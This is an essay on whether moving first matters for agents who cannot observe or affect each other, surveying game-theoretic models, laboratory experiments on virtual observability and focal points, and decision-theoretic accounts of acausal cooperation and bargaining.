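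In *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000) raise the worry that putting moves in an order, even one nobody sees, can break a game's symmetry. Their example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a soccer match. If both go to the concert, the first person gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the match, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places, both get nothing. The payoff matrix is symmetric because swapping both the two people and the names of the two events gives the same game. Neither of the usual game trees has this symmetry, because one person has to be at the root.

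The choice of tree might also affect what people expect. Sudhölter and colleagues think the two are more likely to end up at the concert if both know that the concert-lover chooses first, even though the other person can't see the choice. If the soccer fan chooses first, the match seems more likely. They cite experiments by the psychologist Amnon Rapoport, who found in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (1997) that people play some games differently when the tree changes but the matrix doesn't.

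Their remedy is a larger tree that includes the different orders of play, so that nobody is first in the game as a whole. They prove that only one method of turning every finite matrix into a tree preserves the symmetries, stays consistent when some strategies are removed, and keeps the tree as small as possible. For Chicken, one can picture a coin toss, unseen by either driver, that decides who moves first.

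This seems to represent two isolated civilisations better than either of the ordinary trees, since neither civilisation knows which came first. It also shows how much the worry about expectations depends on shared knowledge. The concert-lover gains only because both people know that she chooses first and each expects the other to be guided by it. If she chose first but nobody knew it, the order couldn't guide anyone's choice.

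### Decisions placed in spacetime

A game tree needs a player at the root, but relativity doesn't always determine who moves first. Fourny therefore starts from where and when the decisions happen, and builds the tree afterwards.

The first step is to give every decision a position in spacetime, so an agent who makes several decisions has several positions. The next is to draw an arrow from one decision to another if and only if the second lies in the first's future light cone. The resulting graph shows which decisions could have influenced which, and its arrows never form a loop.

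The graph alone doesn't describe the game, because some decisions arise only if earlier ones went a certain way. In Fourny's example, Peter chooses between a and b while John chooses between c and d, with no contact between them. Later, when Mary could have heard from both, she gets a choice between e and f only if Peter picked a and John picked c. Fourny calls (a, c) the contingency coordinates of her decision. The game's description has to include them because the light cones show only what Mary could know about, not which options she will have.

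One builds the tree by listing the decisions in an order that respects all the arrows, then adding each in turn to the branches where it arises. Two positions belong to the same information set if they differ only in choices outside the deciding player's past light cone. In the example, John's two positions, after a and after b, form one information set, because no signal from Peter could have reached him. Mary can tell (a, c) from every other combination.

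Chicken becomes one of two games, depending on where and when the drivers decide. If their decisions are spacelike separated, there are no arrows and either driver can be listed first, which gives the two trees with asterisks. If Bob's decision lies in the future light cone of Alice's, he has one decision to make if she swerved and another if she went straight, which gives the tree without asterisks. These are the two extremes of Fourny's model. When all the decisions are spacelike separated, the game is an ordinary matrix, and when each decision lies in the future light cone of the one before it, the game is like chess, in which each player sees every earlier move.

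Most arrangements fall in between and allow many lists. In Fourny's example of six decisions, the list can be a, b, c, d, e, f or a, d, b, c, e, f. Moving d past c and then past b turns the first list into the second. Both lists respect the arrows, so d must be spacelike separated from both b and c, and each swap is an interchange of moves. Swaps of this kind can turn any permitted list into any other, so Fourny gets the same matrix whichever list he picks.

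The same holds for agents with long histories. Suppose each of two isolated civilisations makes ten yes-or-no decisions. Each civilisation's own decisions have a definite order, but there are 184,756 ways to merge the two sequences into a single list. They all give the same matrix, in which each side picks one of 1,024 possible sequences of answers. Saying which civilisation moved first would mean choosing among the lists, and that choice changes none of the payoffs.

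Fourny can always find a list because a loop of arrows would require a path through spacetime that returned to its own past, which special relativity doesn't allow. Games defined without spacetime can contain such loops. De Lara (2024) describes three players, Alice, Bob and Carol, who sit around a circular table with their eyes closed. Each must extend either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two hands touch, the third player hears a clap. Each player's strategy says which hand to extend after a clap and which to extend if there is none. Every combination of strategies is consistent with exactly one outcome. For example, if all three plan to extend the left hand when they hear nothing, no hands meet, nobody hears a clap, and all three extend the left hand as planned. Yet the game can't start, because each player must first find out whether the other two have touched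 hands. The game has no tree because no player can be at the root. Isolated agents present the opposite difficulty, since any of them could be at the root.

Fourny's construction also assumes that players know everything in their past light cones. Real players may not learn everything they could have, because they lose letters or fail to look. Light cones are transitive, so knowledge in the model is too, and the model can't represent poker, where players hide their cards. This limits what the model can represent between agents in contact, but it doesn't affect isolated agents, because no agent's moves are in another's past light cone.

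The paper's own solution for these games relies on a more controversial assumption. In a Nash equilibrium, each player considers what would happen if they alone acted differently and everybody's expectations stayed the same. Fourny assumes instead that the players predict one another perfectly, and would have done so whatever they had chosen. If Mary had chosen differently, the others would have expected that choice. He proves that if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, at most one outcome meets this requirement, and no alternative to it would be better for one player without being worse for another.

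Even with perfect prediction, Alice profits from moving first in Chicken only when Bob sees her move. Hidden Chicken has no surviving outcome. Alice would reject a predicted crash, since swerving guarantees her at least 2. Once both players have ruled out a crash, going straight would give Alice 4, so she rejects any outcome that gives her less. Bob reasons the same way, and no outcome gives both of them 4. If Bob can see Alice's move, he can't count on getting 4 by going straight, because he may see that she has already gone straight. The outcome in which she goes straight and he swerves then survives.

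### A blurred view of the first move

So far Bob has seen either everything or nothing. Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that even a small chance that the second player sees the first move incorrectly can remove the first mover's advantage completely, at least if neither player randomises.

Suppose that Alice and Bob each run a firm and choose a large or small output, with these payoffs:

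| | Bob small | Bob large |
|---|---|---|
| Alice small | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Alice large | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |

Alice gets 1 more from a small output than from a large one, whatever Bob does. So if he can't see her choice, she chooses small, he chooses large, and each gets 4. If he sees it perfectly, she can get 5 by choosing large, because his best response is then small.

If Bob's report of Alice's choice is wrong 1% of the time, there is no equilibrium in which she definitely chooses large. In such an equilibrium, Bob would be certain of her choice, so he would treat a report of "small" as a mistake and choose small whatever the report said. But then Alice could switch to small and get 6. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the hidden game, in which each gets 4. There too, Bob ignores the report, even though it is 99% reliable, because he is already certain what Alice will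 do.

In Chicken, the same argument shows that Alice can get her best outcome but isn't guaranteed it. There is again an equilibrium in which Bob goes straight whatever he sees and Alice swerves. If she unexpectedly went straight, he would very probably see it, assume he had misread her move, and crash. Backward induction ruled out this plan when Bob could see perfectly, but it can't now because he is never sure which position he is in.

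Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the advantage returns if players can randomise. In the example with firms, suppose Alice chooses large 99% of the time and small 1% of the time. A report of "small" is then as likely to be right (1% × 99%) as wrong (99% × 1%), which leaves Bob indifferent between his options and so willing to randomise too. If he always chooses small after a report of "large", and chooses small about 49% of the time after a report of "small", Alice expects about 4.99 from either choice and has no reason to change. Her payoff is almost what she would get if he saw her choice perfectly.

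This equilibrium is delicate, because Alice has to choose small exactly as often as Bob's reports are wrong. In a third equilibrium, she chooses large only 1% of the time and expects about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore also needed a theory of which equilibrium rational players would select, and under theirs, players select the one in which Alice expects near 5. Someone who doubts that theory can accept their calculation and still doubt that Alice will get her advantage.

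Either way, the advantage disappears when the reports are bad enough. If they are wrong with probability ε, Alice's payoff in the favourable equilibrium is

5 − ε/(1 − 2ε),

which falls from 5 when Bob sees perfectly to 4.5 when a quarter of the reports are wrong. Beyond that, even if Bob responds to the reports as strongly as he can, they reward Alice too little for choosing large. The only equilibrium left is the one from the hidden game, and she gets 4. Isolated agents are well past this point. If Alice and Bob can never affect each other, any "report" of her choice that reaches him is unconnected to what she did, and he could do as well by tossing a coin.

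## Do people act differently when they know who moved first?

In some games they do, even though they can't see the first move and, according to game theory, the order shouldn't matter. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) had people play a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which each player can insist or yield. If only one insists, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get nothing. As in Chicken, there is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player insists 75% of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.5.

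In one condition, the players chose simultaneously. In the other, one player chose first and both knew this, but the second player didn't learn what the first had chosen. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, gives the results:

| | First player insists | Second player yields |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choices | 62% | 35% |
| Unseen first move | 88% | 70% |

If we pair choices at random at these rates, knowing the order raises the first player's average payoff from about 1.8 to 3.8 and lowers the second player's from about 1.9 to 1.4. The second player was still right to yield, because against someone who insists 88% of the time, yielding earns 1.76 on average and insisting earns 0.72.

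Cooper and colleagues were originally studying what happens when player 1 can take a fixed payment instead of playing. According to Sadanand and Tsakas (2023) in *Selten's Horse*, Cooper and colleagues expected player 1 to get the better outcome only when the threat to take the payment was credible. To their surprise, player 1 mostly got it even when there was no payment to take.

### Acting as if the move could be seen

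Camerer's explanation is virtual observability, the hypothesis that knowing somebody has already moved affects people much as seeing the move would. Weber, Camerer and Knez turned this into a procedure for predicting play, which Capra and colleagues set out in five steps:

1. Take a game in which players can't see earlier moves.
2. Keep the order of moves, but pretend that everybody can see them.
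3. Solve this new game by backward induction.
4. If the solution is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, predict that people will play it.
5. If it isn't, predict that the order will make no difference.

When Alice moves first in hidden Chicken, step 3 gives the outcome in which she goes straight and Bob swerves. This is also an equilibrium of the hidden game, so the procedure predicts it. If Bob moves first, the procedure predicts that he goes straight and Alice swerves.

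Step 5 applies to the earlier example of two firms choosing their output. If Bob could see Alice's choice, she would choose a large output and he would choose a small one. Those choices are not an equilibrium of the game in which her choice is hidden, so the procedure predicts that Alice gains nothing by going first.

Camerer admits that it isn't clear why people behave this way. He suggests that when one player explicitly moves first, the others think harder about her motives, and she takes advantage of this. People do seem to think differently about the past and the future. Many dislike watching a recorded match, for example, even if they don't know the score. He also describes an experiment with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, one hoping to match and the other hoping to differ. Players who wanted to differ were more likely to pick a side themselves if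 they moved first, and to let a chance device pick if their opponent had already moved. They seemed more reluctant to bet on a guess about what somebody had done than about what somebody would do. This is good evidence that timing affects how people think about a hidden choice, but it doesn't show that they treat the choice as visible.

### "First" as a label

The results of Cooper and colleagues have a simpler explanation. The players need some way to agree on an equilibrium, and "whoever goes first gets the larger share" is an obvious one. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can often coordinate without communicating because one option, called a focal point, stands out to all of them.

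The simplest examples are games in which people win a prize for naming the same thing. Camerer reports that 87% of players chose heads over tails, half chose John when asked for a boy's name, and 40% chose 1 when they could name any number. When researchers asked for a favourite day of the year, 6% chose Christmas, but 44% chose it when they had to match someone else's answer. So players who had to match were looking for an answer that others would also look for, not just naming what they liked.

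Schelling used the term "tacit bargaining" for games like this in which the players also have conflicting interests. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) give the Battle of the Sexes as the simplest kind. On this view, any difference between the players that both notice could help them coordinate as well as moving first does. Cooper and colleagues thought that offering the fixed payment to only one player created a focal point by making the players different.

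The Battle of the Sexes can't easily tell us which explanation is right, because both predict that the first player insists and the second yields. Weber and colleagues therefore turned to a "weak link" game, in which everybody prefers the same equilibrium. Three players each choose an effort level from 1 to 7, and each player's payoff is

0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort).

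If all three choose the same level, nobody gains by changing alone, so there are seven equilibria of this kind. Each player gets 1.3 if all choose 7 and 0.7 if all choose 1. High effort is risky, because a player who chooses 7 gets only 0.1 if anyone else chooses 1. If the players could see each other's moves, the first could safely choose 7, knowing that the others would gain by following. Virtual observability predicts more effort when the players move in a known order. A rule that settles whose favourite equilibrium to play predicts no change, because all three have the same favourite.

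Average effort was about one level higher when the players moved in a known order. This result favours virtual observability, though Weber and colleagues say the effect was not substantial. It also doesn't rule out every version of the focal-point explanation, since calling somebody "first" might make that person feel like a leader and the others like followers.

Weber and colleagues also tested the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In this version, the responder stated the smallest acceptable offer without seeing the actual one. Any split can then be an equilibrium, because when the offer equals the responder's minimum, neither player gains by changing alone. If moves were visible, whoever went first could claim almost everything, so virtual observability predicts that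 the order will matter a great deal. The order had only a small effect on responders, and offers were nearly identical whether the proposer went first, the responder went first, or both chose simultaneously. They suspected that concern for fairness had crowded out the effect. That is plausible, but it makes virtual observability harder to test, because any weak result can be attributed to fairness.

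### Li's replication

Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, noticed a problem with the weak-link experiment. The players stayed in the same groups, the same person always went first, and everybody saw the results after each round, so the others knew the first player's previous moves even though they couldn't see her current one. By choosing high effort in round 1, at some risk to herself, she could show that she meant to do the same in round 2.

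Li first repeated the original design with students in Shanghai. Each session had 24 students in fixed groups of three, who played ten rounds. Average effort was again about one level higher when they moved in a known order. Li then kept the order but reshuffled the groups every round. Average effort started at only 3.3 and fell to about 1.2 in the last three rounds. The lowest effort in a group rose above 1 in only 2 of 30 cases.

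Li concluded that the apparent effect of timing came entirely from signalling between rounds. But the experiment with reshuffled groups had only nine students, and Li compared it with fixed groups. Li did not test reshuffled players who chose simultaneously, so effort might have collapsed because people trust changing partners less.

A second experiment did include that comparison. Li had 42 students play the stag hunt, a two-player game with the same conflict between a good outcome and a safe choice. Each player gets 0.9 if both take the risky option and 0.3 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets nothing and the other gets 0.6. Partners changed every round. When one player moved first unseen, players took the risk 9% of the time in one session and 29% in another. When they chose simultaneously, the figures were 41% and 8%. Pooling the sessions gives 21% for the unseen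 first move and 23% for simultaneous choices, which is no sign of an effect. However, the sessions varied so much that a modest effect could easily go undetected with only four of them.

Li also mentions a weak-link experiment with fixed groups in which everyone chose at the same time, but each player had the label "first", "second" or "last". The labels raised effort as much as the order of choosing had in the original experiment. Li gives no figures, so this result deserves less weight. If it is correct, it is strong evidence for the focal-point explanation, because nobody actually chose first.

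### Order without a history

Signalling between rounds can't explain an effect among players who learn nothing from one round to the next. Rapoport describes an experiment with 45 students at the University of Haifa, in groups of five. Each student asked for points from a shared pool and got them unless the group's requests added up to more than the pool held, in which case everybody got nothing. The students knew their place in the order, which changed from trial to trial, but didn't see the other requests or the outcomes.

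These are the average requests by position, alongside results from an earlier experiment in which students could see the requests made before their own:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier requests hidden | 139 | 122 | 116 | 103 | 102 |
| Earlier requests visible | 172 | 135 | 125 | 104 | 102 |

Students who moved earlier asked for more even when nobody would see their request. Requests fell by 37 points from the first position to the fifth, roughly half the 70-point drop when requests were visible. Students also expected the others to follow this pattern. Rapoport concludes that some people use their position in the order and others ignore it.

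The averages combine three conditions. In two of them, the students knew only the range of possible pool sizes, and position had a clear effect. In the third, they knew the pool held exactly 500 points, and average requests fell only from 95 to 85, a trend that was not statistically significant. Perhaps the students ignored the order because an equal split of 100 points each was a more obvious focal point.

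Muller and Sadanand (2003), in *Order of Play, Forward Induction, and Presentation Effects in Two-Person Games*, studied 1,800 one-shot games among 120 people, including the Battle of the Sexes. Knowing the order of moves shifted people's choices from those they made in simultaneous play towards those they made when they could see the first move. The effect was weaker in more complicated games. How the experimenters presented the game also mattered a lot. Showing people a game tree instead of a table seemed to make them think in sequence even when they chose simultaneously.

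Li may therefore be right about the weak-link game but not about every game. The stronger evidence comes from games in which players must decide who gets more, where a focal point is especially useful.

Moving first can also hurt. Sadanand and Tsakas tested two versions of a three-player game called Selten's Horse. In one, the third player chooses left or right before the others move. If he chooses left, the other two can settle for 3 each, which leaves him with 2. But if they feel sure that he chose left, they can take 4 each and leave him with nothing. Some first movers went for the outcome they liked best, and the others guessed this and exploited it. Across both versions, people acted to some extent as if the next player could see their move, but not as if players after that could. This effect, called virtual observability, was more common in the version with the third player first, which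 the researchers thought people found more complex. That doesn't fit well with Muller and Sadanand's finding that complexity weakens the effect.

### Games with only one equilibrium

If people use the order of moves only to choose among equilibria, the order should make no difference in a game with only one equilibrium. Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Amnon Rapoport tested this in 1998, asking whether an unseen first move could support silent threats or behaviour outside equilibrium. Capra and colleagues report that the three found no effect of timing in games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out inferior strategies.

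Capra and colleagues tested this again in late 2025, with 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California. One of their games was the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim between $4 and $8, in steps of 50 cents. If the claims match, each traveller gets that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, plus $1 for the traveller who made it and minus $1 for the other. Each traveller wants to claim slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $4.

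Each participant played once with simultaneous claims and once in a known order with hidden claims. Nobody received feedback until the end of the experiment, so participants couldn't learn from earlier play.

| | Average claim | Share claiming $4 |
|---|---|---|
| First movers | $5.57 | 37% |
| Second movers | $6.14 | 15% |
| Simultaneous | $5.94 | 26% |

If order made no difference, chance would produce a gap between first and second movers' average claims as large as the one observed about 4% of the time, and a gap as large as the one in the share claiming $4 about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker that first movers claimed less than they did in simultaneous play. Their average claim was 27 cents lower, and Capra and colleagues report a 4.1% probability of a drop that large arising by chance. But they used a one-sided test in a direction that neither of their hypotheses had predicted,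 and a two-sided test would double the figure to about 8%. Second movers' average claims hardly changed from simultaneous play.

The five-step procedure predicts that the order of moves won't matter in this game, but it did. If the second traveller could see the first claim, he would undercut it by 50 cents. The first would therefore do best to claim $8, and the second would claim $7.50. Those claims are not an equilibrium when the first claim is hidden, so step 5 predicts no effect.

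Capra and colleagues also propose a looser hypothesis, General Virtual Observability, which drops the requirement in step 4. The first mover mistakenly believes that the second will see her choice and respond to it in his own interest. The second mover understands how she thinks and responds to what she will probably do. If the first traveller claims n dollars, for any n above 4, she expects the other to claim n − 0.5, so she expects to receive

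(n − 0.5) − 1 = n − 1.5.

This is $6.50 if she claims $8 and $4 if she claims $4. General Virtual Observability therefore predicts high claims from both travellers, especially the first. In the experiment, first movers claimed less than second movers, which is the opposite of the predicted difference.

Capra and colleagues suggest that going first makes people think more carefully about the game, citing a 2016 hide-and-seek experiment by Stefan Penczynski in which players reasoned in more sophisticated ways when they moved in sequence. This would differ from the effect Camerer described, in which the second player thinks harder about the first. It also doesn't explain why second movers seem to have been less likely to claim $4 than people who chose simultaneously.

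In their other game, a trust game, an investor with $4 decides how much to pass to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to send back without knowing how much the investor passed. If the trustee sends back less than twice what the investor passed, the transfer fails and each gets $2. The only equilibrium is for both to send nothing. General Virtual Observability predicts that an investor who moves first will pass all $4, expecting the trustee to infer this and return enough for the transfer to go through. It predicts that both will send nothing if the trustee moves first.

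Investors passed $1.94 on average when they went first and $1.98 when they went second. Trustees returned $5.37 when they went first and $5.52 when they went second. Neither difference is statistically significant. The original procedure correctly predicts no effect here, but people were far from the equilibrium it starts from. Concern for fairness may again have mattered more than the order of moves.

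### Believing that a hidden choice has influence

General Virtual Observability adapts Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey's idea of "magical equilibrium". In a magical equilibrium, players have an illusion of causality, which means they believe one event causes another when the two are unconnected. The first mover acts as if her hidden choice will change what the second mover does.

Alice's choice under this illusion depends on how she thinks Bob will respond. Capra and colleagues contrast their hypothesis with a 2017 model by Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski, in which players believe others will copy them. In Chicken, the two beliefs lead to opposite choices. If Alice believes Bob will respond in his own interest, she goes straight, expecting him to swerve. If she believes he will copy her, she swerves, because she prefers 3 to the 0 she would get from a crash. So even if we knew that people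 exaggerate the influence of a hidden choice, we couldn't yet say whether going first would make them aggressive or cooperative.

### From the laboratory to isolated agents

These experiments give some support to the idea that isolated agents could coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, most second players yielded even though they weren't told what the first player had chosen. Two agents who know the same fact about their situation can sometimes use it to settle a conflict without communicating.

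Laboratory players know who is first because the experimenter tells them both, and each can assume that the other heard it too. Two isolated civilisations have no experimenter to tell them.

The laboratory condition that researchers call simultaneous is a closer equivalent to the situation of causally isolated agents. Capra and colleagues told participants in that condition to make their claims whenever they were ready. In most pairs, one person must have confirmed a claim at least slightly before the other, but neither knew who had. The researchers reasonably treated these claims as simultaneous and used them as the baseline for measuring the effect of a known order. In Li's experiment, the players all knew who was labeled "first", although nobody actually moved first. If Li's brief report is right, they responded to the label anyway.

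The players also had much in common. Rapoport's were all students in Haifa, Li's were all students in Shanghai, and Capra and colleagues recruited theirs from one group of colleges. People who have spent years waiting in queues may easily agree that whoever comes first should get more. Agents from elsewhere might have learned the opposite from something like an auction, where the latest bid replaces the earlier ones. If Alice thinks the first claim wins and Bob thinks the last one does, telling them both that Alice moved first will make each insist on their own claim.

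Some focal points might depend less on a common culture. Somebody in another galaxy might well choose 1 as the obvious number, though nobody there would choose "John" as the obvious name. Two isolated agents could both think of 1, or of the rule "whoever was first gets more", without knowing anything about each other's history. But they would still not know which of them the rule favoured.

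## Can agents who cannot affect each other have anything to bargain over?

Two isolated civilisations need a rule about who gets more only if they have something to divide. In an ordinary bargain, each side can do something for the other. Alice's civilisation can't send anything to Bob's, but it can change its own part of the universe, and Bob may care what happens there. If he wants as much music as possible to exist, wherever it is, she can serve his goal by building concert halls that he will never hear about. But nothing she builds can cause him to do anything for her, so it is less clear why she would build them. Whether she has a reason to depends on what counts as a reason to act, which decision theorists disagree about.

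### A dilemma against a near-copy

The disagreement is easiest to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can cooperate, which gives the other player 2, or defect, which gives the defector 1:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that Bob is a near-copy of Alice who thinks about such choices almost exactly as she does, and that neither can affect the other.

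In causal decision theory, an agent judges each option by its effects. Alice can't influence Bob, so the probability q that he cooperates is the same whatever she does. She expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so a causal reasoner always defects.

In evidential decision theory, an agent judges each option by the outcome she should expect if she takes it, whether or not her choice would cause that outcome. Suppose Bob matches Alice's choice with probability p. If Alice cooperates, her expected payoff is 2p. If she defects, it is p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates when p exceeds 0.75. At p = 0.9, for example, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

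Bob's general niceness is beside the point. If he cooperated 90% of the time whatever Alice did, her choice would tell her nothing about his, and she should defect. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives a general rule. An evidential reasoner cooperates when the benefit to the other player is greater than

(what she gives up) / (P(C | C) − P(C | D)),

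where P(C | C) is the probability that the other player cooperates if she does, and P(C | D) is the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Here she gives up 1 to provide 2, so her choice must shift the probability of his cooperating by more than a half. With a match probability of p, the shift is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which again gives 0.75.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. An agent who follows it chooses as if her choice determined the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, much as the answer to a sum determines what two calculators of the same model will display. If Alice follows the theory and Bob runs exactly the same procedure, either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, so Alice cooperates. If Bob runs it only with probability s, and his choice is otherwise unrelated to hers, cooperating lowers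 her payoff by 1 but gives her an extra 2 with probability s. She therefore cooperates when s is above 1/2. An evidential reasoner with the same beliefs would agree, because her cooperating rather than defecting also raises the probability that Bob cooperates by s.

### Evidence runs both ways

None of these calculations includes a date, so p would be the same whether Bob chose a year before Alice, a year after her, or at a spacelike separation, where their order depends on the reference frame.

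No one could work out from p who was first either, because correlation has no direction. Suppose an onlooker thinks that each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and that their choices match 80% of the time. Then the probability is 40% that both cooperate, 40% that both defect, and 10% for each of the two mixed outcomes. These probabilities stay the same if Alice and Bob swap places, so learning that either one cooperated would raise the onlooker's estimate that the other did from 50% to 80%.

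One agent's choice can be stronger evidence about the other's than the reverse. Suppose that Alice is equally likely to cooperate or not, and that Bob is certain to cooperate if she does and 60% likely to if she doesn't. Her cooperating raises the probability that he cooperates by 40 percentage points, while his cooperating raises the probability that she does by 62.5 points. By Oesterheld's rule, Bob has enough reason to cooperate and Alice doesn't, which is good for her. Her advantage comes from Bob being inclined to cooperate anyway, and she would have it whichever of them acted earlier.

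Correlation also changes the game of Chicken, where Alice gained a lot by visibly going first. Suppose she plays a near-copy who makes the same choice as her with probability p. If she swerves, she expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. If she goes straight, she expects 4(1 − p). An evidential reasoner therefore swerves whenever p is above 0.4. Two such drivers who are sure to match each other both swerve, without either needing to go first.

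Alice probably can't do better by deciding that the rational policy is "swerve, unless you are Alice". Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis who tries this in a similar game, and points out that the other players have no reason to care about Dennis in particular. They share his more general thought, "everybody should cooperate except me", and if he acts on it, they probably will too. A private claim of priority has the same problem. If Alice goes straight because she has recorded that she was first, her near-copy has probably recorded the same thing about himself, and they crash. Her claim can help her only if something makes both of them accept it and reject his.

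### Learning what the other did

Order does matter once one agent has learned what the other did. Suppose Alice learns Bob's choice before she makes her own. Defecting gets her 3 instead of 2 if he cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if he defected. The probability p no longer applies, because it described what she should expect before she knew his choice. Her own choice now gives her no further evidence about his, so an evidential reasoner defects, just as a causal reasoner does.

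This is bad for Bob too. If he foresees that Alice will see his choice and defect regardless, his best response is to defect as well, so both get 1 instead of 2. Informational priority was worth having in Chicken, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy, it leaves both players worse off than if neither had known anything.

Oesterheld illustrates the idea that "lack of knowledge is evidential power" with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. Each can cooperate by giving $2 to every other participant, or defect by keeping $5. If all cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. An evidential reasoner who expects the others to choose as she does decides to cooperate and goes to mail her answer. The postal worker, who has learned to predict these games almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the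 other 19 will defect. Her choice is no longer useful evidence of what the others will do, so she switches to defecting. The prediction comes true because all the other participants have had the same conversation. They would also have defected if told that everyone else was cooperating.

Permanently isolated agents never receive news of each other's choices. This prevents either from having informational priority, and it also partly protects the only kind of cooperation open to them. But an agent that predicted the other's choice accurately enough would be in much the same position as one that had heard the news. An updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, would keep cooperating in either case.

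### Trade without contact

Most agents elsewhere are presumably not near-copies of Alice, and they want different things. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who have no contact, in which each serves the other's goals because it expects the other to do the same. According to the community site LessWrong, the traders don't need to be similar or know that the other exists, but each must be able to predict how the other would behave. An agent could put more effort into the goals of partners it thinks more likely to exist, and none into the goals of partners too weak to help it.

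*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) illustrates what such agents could gain by cooperating, with an example derived from one by Stuart Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either agent's goal. Every unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her, whoever spends it. Spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each agent's location, so x units spent on it in one location are worth √(2x) to him. If each agent spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

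Suppose each spends 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's. She gets 8 + 3 = 11, and he gets √4 + √4 = 4. Both are better off, because the first units spent on Bob's goal in Alice's region achieve much more than the last ones he was spending at home. Both also gain if each spends any other amount z between 1.25 and 2.5 on his goal. Within this range, Alice prefers a lower z and Bob a higher one, so they do have something to bargain over.

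Oesterheld proposed that people should cooperate in this way across a multiverse, a term that for him includes a single universe if it is large enough. A universe that large probably contains many agents who think about such problems as we do but have different values. By helping their values whenever this requires little sacrifice from us, we gain evidence that they are doing the same for ours. He suggests that everybody should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' goals.

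Oesterheld admits that correlations between real agents are much weaker than in the thought experiments, but he relies on the large number of agents to make up for this. If our cooperating raised the probability of cooperation by one percentage point for each of a billion agents, we could expect 10 million more cooperators. Some agents might be inclined to do the opposite of what we do, but this can't be the general pattern, because if A does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same.

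The agents we help also don't have to be the ones who help us. In one of his examples, six players sit in a circle, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next. Nobody can repay the player who gives to them, but if all six think alike, each has reason to give. He says in an online invitation to comment on a draft of the paper that nobody has to check what the others did. It is enough to know beforehand that they reason similarly.

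The 1% figure is the weak point, because nobody can measure how far a choice made on Earth correlates with choices in an unobservable civilisation. If the true figure were zero, a billion agents would make no difference. Some of the work has since moved on to whether people's choices resemble those of AI systems, judging by the titles that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists up to 2025. The centre, which published Oesterheld's paper, says the topic is not currently one of its research priorities.

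### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein turned the proposal into a formal bargaining problem. The players are universes, each containing a civilisation that can cooperate in this way. Every player has a type, which covers its values and its circumstances. All the players start from the same probabilities for how types are distributed, called a common prior. Each then learns its own type but nobody else's, and chooses once. If there are n players, a player of type t expects to get

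(what it does for itself) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × (what a player of type t′ does for type t),

where p(t′ | t) is the probability that it gives to any other player having type t′, and the sum runs over all types. When n is large, almost everything depends on the other players.

The model also needs a disagreement point, which is what the players would get without a compromise, and a rule for choosing among the compromises that improve on it. Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. When players are uncertain about one another, each type's gain counts in proportion to that type's prior probability. In the example with Alice and Bob, who have no such uncertainty, this solution sets z at about 1.85, which gives Alice 11.31 and Bob 3.84.

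The model's definitions include no order of moves. The players are numbered from 1 to n, but Treutlein mostly assumes that reshuffling the numbers would change neither the probabilities nor the payoffs, so being player 1 means nothing. He does use the word "first" in defending the Nash solution, which he thinks many civilisations would discover before any rival solution because it is so simple. That could make it a focal point. But "first" here refers to the order of discoveries within each civilisation's own history, so nobody has to compare dates between civilisations.

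Priority might still help to select an outcome, because the model allows many. Treutlein adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one given what it indicates about the others' choices. Any definite set of choices that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium qualifies. In Chicken, both players swerving qualifies, because 3 each is more than the 8/3 each from the mixed equilibrium. The two outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves also qualify, so only the crash is ruled out. If both drivers accepted that Alice was first, they could settle on her favourite outcome without either being irrational.

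A dispute over priority would do much less harm in the resource example than in Chicken. Suppose both agents assume they were first and that the first agent sets the terms. Alice then acts on z = 1.25 and Bob on z = 2.5. She gets 8.75 + 2.5 = 11.25, and he gets about 3.82. Both still do better than without trade, and they waste only a little by failing to agree.

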